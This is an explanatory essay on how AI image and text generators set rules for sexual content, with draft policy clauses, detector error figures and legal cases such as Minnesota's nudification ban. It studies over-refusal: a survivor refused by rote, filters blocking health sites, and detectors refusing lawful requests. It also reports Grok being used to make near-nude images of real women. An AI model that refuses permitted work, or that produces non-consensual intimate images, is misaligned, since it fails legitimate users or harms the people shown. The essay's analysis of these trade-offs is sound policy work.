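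Anthropic treats this as an exception to its usual preference. The Decoder reports that generating CSAM is among the few things Claude must never do. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect such limits even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise. A persuasive argument for producing such an image is much more likely to contain a mistake the model has missed than to be right, and refusing in the rare case where it is right does little harm.

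Fake nudes of real adults call for a firm rule for a different reason, which is that the model cannot verify consent. Judgment helps when the conversation contains the relevant facts, as it often does when a nurse asks about an injury or a student asks about a novel, but more careful thought cannot establish whether the person depicted consented.

The case for judgment is strongest for text about sex and abuse. Survivors, teachers, doctors and novelists all have good reasons to write about these subjects, and the wording of a request often shows what they need. Askell and colleagues argue that failing to help is never automatically safe. If a survivor describes what happened to her and gets a standard refusal, she has been treated as a suspect and may not try again.

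Askell and colleagues also worry about what a model learns from rigid rules. In their example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and behave accordingly in other situations. By the same reasoning, a model trained to refuse anything that mentions children and sex might become less willing to discuss abuse at all. Explaining why the rule exists should reduce this risk, because the reasons for refusing to produce abuse images are also reasons for helping a victim.

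A categorical rule spares the model from deciding whether an exception is justified, but the model still has to decide whether a request falls within the rule, which can be just as hard. "Never sexualize a minor" is absolute, but applying it requires interpreting "sexualize" and deciding whether the figure is a minor. Users who cannot argue for an exception will argue about those words instead.

OpenAI has moved somewhat towards relying on its models' judgment. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including minimising harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core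 Values* (2026). Firm boundaries can support a ban on a type of image whatever its effects, while taking account of consequences requires the model to consider who might be hurt.

The new structure makes the change look larger than it was. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had kept its red lines, which in 2025 included a ban on using its models to create CSAM. He still sees the Spec as a set of rules, whereas the constitution emphasizes character, and he thinks the difference between the companies may have grown.

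OpenAI now puts more emphasis on violations of the law when it explains what its highest-level rules are for. The law is an awkward guide for fake nudes because countries disagree about whether making one is a crime. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec recognised that legal limits could depend on where the developer and the user were. If the model relied on local law alone, a woman's protection from a colleague who wanted a fake nude of her would depend on where he was when he typed the request.

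## Writing a content specification: a worked example

Suppose a developer is writing the rules on sexual content for an assistant that produces text and images for users in many countries. When a request arrives, the model has the text of the request, any picture the user uploaded, the conversation so far and any output it has already generated. This is usually not enough to determine whether the person shown agreed, whose face it is, what the user intends, where the picture will go or whether it will hurt anyone.

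Most laws on sexual images of adults depend on those facts, so the developer has to replace each one with a proxy.

| Legal element | Proxy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent age | How old the figure looks, plus details such as a school year | Refuses young-looking adults and passes some figures who look 17 |
| Identity | An uploaded photograph, a name in the request, or a face the model recognises | Misses private people whom the model has no way of recognising |
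| Consent | An identity check on the person shown and a record of their agreement | Accepts forged or coerced consent, and refuses willing people who won't show identification |
| Realism | Whether the output looks like a photograph | Splits borderline pictures arbitrarily |
| Intent | What the user has written | Misses anyone who keeps quiet about a bad motive, and takes some jokes seriously |
| Later sharing | None, so the developer assumes that any image may spread | Refuses images that would have stayed private |
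| Injury | None, so the developer assumes that some kinds of image injure people | Refuses harmless images of those kinds and misses harmful images of other kinds |
| Serious value | The stated purpose and the surrounding conversation | Believes false claims of artistic purpose, and refuses artists who don't explain themselves |

Apparent age and realism are the best of these, because the model can assess both from the picture, and English law also goes by how old a figure looks. Consent is the worst, because a man willing to make a nude of a woman without her consent would also tick a box saying he had it.

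### Three drafts

A purely depiction-based draft could be one sentence:

> Never generate an image that shows a sexual act or exposed genitals, buttocks or female breasts.

So could a purely harm-based one:

> Do not generate a sexual image if making or sharing it is likely to injure a real person shown in it.

A layered draft combines the two approaches:

> 1. Never generate sexual content showing anyone who is or appears to be under 18.
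> 2. Do not generate a realistic sexual image of an identifiable adult unless the service has verified that adult's consent.
> 3. Decide other requests for sexual content according to context.

Before testing the drafts, the developer has to decide what should happen in each of the seven test cases. Two of the choices in the table below are debatable. The developer wants the model to refuse sexual drawings of invented children. The evidence that such drawings lead to abuse is weak, but possessing some of them is a crime in England, and a user loses very little if the model refuses. The developer wants to allow an explicit cartoon of a head of government, though it might break some companies' existing rules, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph and it is political comment.

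"Unclear" means that two careful graders could disagree, which counts as a wrong result.

| Test case | Intended result | Depiction-based | Harm-based | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Photorealistic nude of an invented adult | Allow | Refuse (wrong) | Allow | Unclear |
| 2. Nude made from a colleague's photograph and kept private | Refuse | Refuse | Unclear | Refuse |
| 3. The same nude, made for posting | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
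| 4. Photorealistic sexual image of an invented child | Refuse | Refuse | Allow (wrong) | Refuse |
| 5. Drawing of the same | Refuse | Refuse | Allow (wrong) | Refuse |
| 6. Figure who looks under 18 but whose maker states that it is an adult | Refuse | Refuse | Allow (wrong) | Unclear |
| 7. Explicit satire of a head of government, as a cartoon | Allow | Refuse (wrong) | Refuse (wrong) | Unclear |
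| 7. The same satire, as a photorealistic picture | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The depiction-based draft wrongly prohibits the invented adult and the cartoon because its criteria don't include whether there is anyone to protect or whether a viewer would believe the picture is real. It would also prohibit a diagram of a breast examination. But it would allow a picture of a clothed child in a sexual pose, since that picture contains neither nudity nor a sexual act.

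The harm-based draft fails to prohibit the three images of invented minors because nobody real is in them. The developer could delete the words "shown in it" so that the draft also covers indirect harm to other children. But then the model would have to decide mid-conversation whether the images cause such harm, which researchers have not settled. The draft gives no clear answer on the private nude because the user says he will show it to nobody. If the model accepts this, injury seems unlikely and the model makes the picture. The draft prohibits the cartoon because satire is often meant to damage a politician's reputation, and the wording makes no exception for damage that is part of political debate.

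The layered draft fails three times and the depiction-based draft twice, but the layered draft fails only because its wording is vague. Graders cannot tell from "according to context" which contexts allow an invented nude or an explicit cartoon. Nor can they tell from "appears to be" whether to judge the disputed figure's age by the picture alone or also by what its maker wrote.

The draft has other faults that the seven cases do not reveal. A survivor's account of childhood abuse is arguably "sexual content" showing a minor. A realistic picture of a colleague stripped to her underwear may not be a "sexual image" at all, although people used Grok to make pictures much like it.

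### The revised draft

> 1. Never generate content that sexualises anyone who is under 18 or looks under 18, in any style. A statement that the figure is an adult does not outweigh its appearance or details such as a school year. If it is unclear whether a figure in a sexual image looks 18, refuse. This clause does not cover medical and educational diagrams, or written accounts of abuse that do not invite arousal.
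> 2. Do not make or edit a realistic image to show an identifiable adult nude, stripped to underwear or swimwear, or taking part in a sexual act, unless the service has checked that adult's identity and recorded their consent to that kind of image. Treat an adult as identifiable if the user supplies their photograph, names them or otherwise makes clear who is meant. The user's word that the adult consented, a promise of privacy or a satirical purpose does not meet this requirement.
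> 3. Otherwise, allow medical, educational, historical and artistic nudity on any service, and sexual images of adults on services restricted to adults, unless the conversation shows that the user wants to use the image to threaten, harass or deceive someone.

The model now refuses the figure of disputed age, and allows the invented adult and the explicit cartoon on services for adults.

The words "stripped to" in clause 2 follow an argument that Minnesota's lawyers made in defending the state's ban on nudification tools. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) distinguishes a competitive swimmer who chooses to appear in a Speedo from a fully clothed person whom software depicts in one. The amount of skin is the same, but only the swimmer chose to show it. The drawback of this wording is that a woman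 who wants to see how a bikini would look on her has to go through the consent check.

Some errors remain. Adults who look under 18 cannot get sexual pictures of themselves even if they prove their age. The model may generate a face that happens to match a real person's. Clause 3 does not block a crude, unrealistic picture meant to humiliate a colleague if the user never mentions that purpose.

### What a detector's errors add up to

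Clause 2 also depends on detecting which requests involve real people. The figures in this example are invented.

A service receives 1,000,000 requests for sexual images in a year. Of these, 10,000 (1%) target a real person without consent, and the other 990,000 are lawful. A detector catches 95% of the 10,000 and wrongly flags 2% of the 990,000.

| Policy | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Lawful requests refused |
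|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 9,500 | 500 | 19,800 |
| Total ban, applied perfectly | 10,000 | 0 | 990,000 |

Although the detector is accurate, about two-thirds of its 29,300 refusals are mistakes. Lawful requests are so much more common than harmful ones that even a small error rate on them produces more refusals than the harmful requests do. The refusal message should therefore not accuse the user of anything.

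A total ban would prevent another 500 harmful images but refuse another 970,200 lawful requests, or about 1,940 for each image prevented. Someone who thinks a fake nude is a grave wrong and synthetic pornography is worthless might accept that. But the developer could prevent more harmful images with fewer refusals per image by making the detector stricter. If a stricter setting caught 99% of harmful requests and flagged 10% of lawful ones, it would stop 400 more harmful images than the original detector and refuse 79,200 more lawful requests, or 198 for each image prevented.

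The answer also depends heavily on who uses the service. If 20% of requests targeted real people, the same detector would miss 10,000 of those requests and wrongly refuse 16,000 lawful ones. A ban would then refuse 78 more lawful requests for each additional harmful image it stopped. A general art tool may therefore need a different policy from an app that attracts people who want to undress their classmates.

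More harmful images get through when users try again. If all 9,500 users whose harmful requests the detector stopped tried once more, and its errors were independent, another 475 images would get through. Suspending accounts after one refusal would prevent this, but it would also lock out the people behind the 19,800 harmless requests refused by mistake. Having a person review an account after several refusals makes more sense.

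### What wrongful refusals cost

Measurements of wrongful refusals by image generators seem to be scarce, but older internet filters provide some evidence. In 2002 Caroline Richardson and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that commercial filters blocked 87% of pornographic sites and 1.4% of health sites at their least restrictive settings, and 91% and 24% at their most restrictive. For some searches about sexual health, such as "condoms", the filters blocked around a tenth of the health sites even at the least restrictive settings.

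Today's models handle context far better than those filters did, so the rates are out of date. But the trade-off probably still exists. A stricter filter can catch only slightly more prohibited material while blocking much more that is acceptable, and information about sex is the most likely to be wrongly blocked.

Medical and artistic images are also at risk, as mistakes by social networks show. In 2020 Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, although the company's rules allowed nudity for that purpose. Facebook removed a photograph of the Venus of Willendorf, a prehistoric figurine, and later apologised.

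Survivors' accounts are harder to protect with a simple exception. In 2021 Facebook removed a Swedish journalist's post that described the rape of a child in clinical detail and quoted the victim. Its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews such decisions, overturned the removal the next year, finding that the post did not sexualise children. An exception limited to non-graphic accounts would not have protected that post, so the test in clause 1 of the revised draft is whether an account invites arousal.

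These cases show what kinds of mistake occur but not how often. A generator's refusal may also do less damage than deleting something a person has already published, because the user can often get the same thing elsewhere. Minnesota's lawyers argue that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take a photograph, and that a satirist can use Photoshop. This is a good answer for most pictures, but it does not help a patient who wants to see how her body would look after surgery, since there is nothing to photograph yet, or a survivor who wants help writing a statement for a court.

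### Which clauses to fix in advance

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, gets its content afterwards, when somebody judges what a driver did. Rules cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. A rule therefore usually costs less overall if the same situation will come up often.

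Requests to undress a person in a photograph are very common and differ little in the ways that matter. Clause 2 should therefore be a rule, which the developer can decide once and the model can apply thousands of times. Clause 1 should be a rule for the same reasons, and because mistakes there are more serious. Requests under clause 3 range from anatomy lessons to political cartoons, and the conversation often contains the relevant facts. Writing a rule for each kind of request would take a lot of work and still leave gaps.

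Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as separate from whether it is a rule, meaning a law that settles its answer in advance. The common complaint that rules catch too much usually applies to simple rules. Clause 1 is a rule, but it still allows diagrams and survivors' accounts. The depiction-based draft is also a rule, and it fails because it is too simple.

When a court applies a standard, it sets a precedent that makes later cases easier to predict, but a model's judgment in one conversation does not carry over to the next. A developer can make up for this by collecting difficult decisions under clause 3, having people review them, and adding the settled ones to the specification as examples.

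### Being stricter than a legislature

The revised draft prohibits some images that an American legislature could not simply ban, such as a non-obscene drawing of an invented child. The First Amendment leaves a private developer free to prohibit them.

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that the amendment may also protect such choices from state interference. Texas had prohibited large social networks from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had passed a related law. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But it explained that Facebook and YouTube make "expressive choices" when they use their written standards to decide what appears in their main feeds. This was true even though the companies accept nearly everything, because the Court considered excluding a few categories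 as much an editorial choice as accepting only a few.

How far this protects an image generator is uncertain, because the case concerned feeds of other people's posts. The majority expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without independent content standards. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) concludes that companies will find it hard to win protection for other kinds of curation. EFF, a digital-rights group, puts more weight on what the Court did protect, including removing or labelling posts under a site's own rules. On either reading, a company has a stronger case for protection if it has written standards and follows them.

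Justice Barrett's separate opinion gives a developer a reason to write the clauses in some detail. She thought the First Amendment protects people who decide what to exclude and use an algorithm to carry out the decision, but she questioned whether it also protects a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leaves the tool to work out what that means. Clauses 1 and 2 look like human decisions that a model carries out, while "Decide according to context" looks more like the instruction to remove "hateful" content.

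The question may never matter much for sexual images, since no state seems to want to force companies to generate them. Developers face a more immediate legal risk from allowing too much.

### Minnesota and the consent exception

In May 2026 Minnesota enacted a ban on nudification tools that MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)* describes as the first of its kind in the country. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" an image, which means realistically depicting an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original image did not show. The person depicted can sue, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

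The law has no exception for consent, so a service that followed clause 2 could still break the law by making a nude for a woman who had proved her identity and agreed. The law also has no exception for good safeguards. If ten of the 500 images that the invented detector missed fell under the law, the maximum penalty would be $5 million. The main exemption is for software that requires the user's own "technical skill", meaning substantial technological or artistic judgement. This would cover conventional photo-editing software.

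Its definition of an intimate part is also broad. According to Gizmodo, it includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and "breast of a human being", and xAI argues it would cover pictures of shirtless men. The state replies that parody is exempt because the law applies only if a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person shown. But a viewer could know that a picture of a shirtless politician in a boxing ring is a joke and still find the chest convincing. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) said the law applies to satire, even of public officials. That seems the better reading for photorealistic pictures.

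xAI sued in July, five days before the law took effect. A federal judge refused to block it in September. He found that the company had waited too long to sue and that the public interest favoured the state "steeply", according to Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, as Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, notes. A federal appeals court then temporarily blocked the law, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported on 2 October.

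The state cites *Moody* because the Supreme Court stressed how hard it is to overturn a whole law before anyone has enforced it. xAI could cite it for the idea that software can carry out a company's expressive choices, but the state answers that Grok is a tool and that any speech belongs to its users.

A developer could switch off the consent exception for users in Minnesota if the law comes back into force. xAI had already changed Grok for users there. Adjusting the specification by location makes sense where local law requires more refusals, but clause 2 should still apply where local law permits making fake nudes.

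### Records and reports

European and English law give a developer reasons to document its safeguards. The European Union judges safeguards partly by whether they "demonstrably" prevent or reduce prohibited output. In England, a supplier who relies on the defence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* must prove that they took all reasonable steps. A developer should therefore keep each version of the specification, the date it took effect, the results of tests, and a record of what it did about complaints.

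An opponent can also use those records against the company. In its complaint, xAI mentioned 50,000 suspended accounts and more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child abuse reports, in 2026 alone. The state used the figures to argue that the company knew how to identify misuse but had failed to stop it. This gives companies an incentive to count less, though a company that had counted nothing would struggle to show an English court that it took all reasonable steps.

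Consent records need particular care because they connect a person's identity documents to a nude image. The service must be able to prove who agreed, when, and to what kind of picture, but it can usually do that without keeping the picture. American law may also require records. It requires producers of sexually explicit images to check performers' ages and keep proof, and it defines producing to include making a computer-manipulated image of an actual person.

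US law also requires online services to report apparent child pornography to NCMEC once they know about it, although they do not have to search for it. The federal definition covers realistic synthetic images but excludes drawings, so a company may have to report some breaches of clause 1 but not others. It should therefore record internally whether an image was realistic and whether it seemed to show an actual child, even though the model refuses to produce both realistic images and drawings.

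A mistaken report can do far more damage than a mistaken refusal. In 2022 the *New York Times* described a father who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the picture as abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. The threshold for refusing can be low, as in clause 1, but a trained person should review the context before a company reports a user whose picture might have an innocent explanation.
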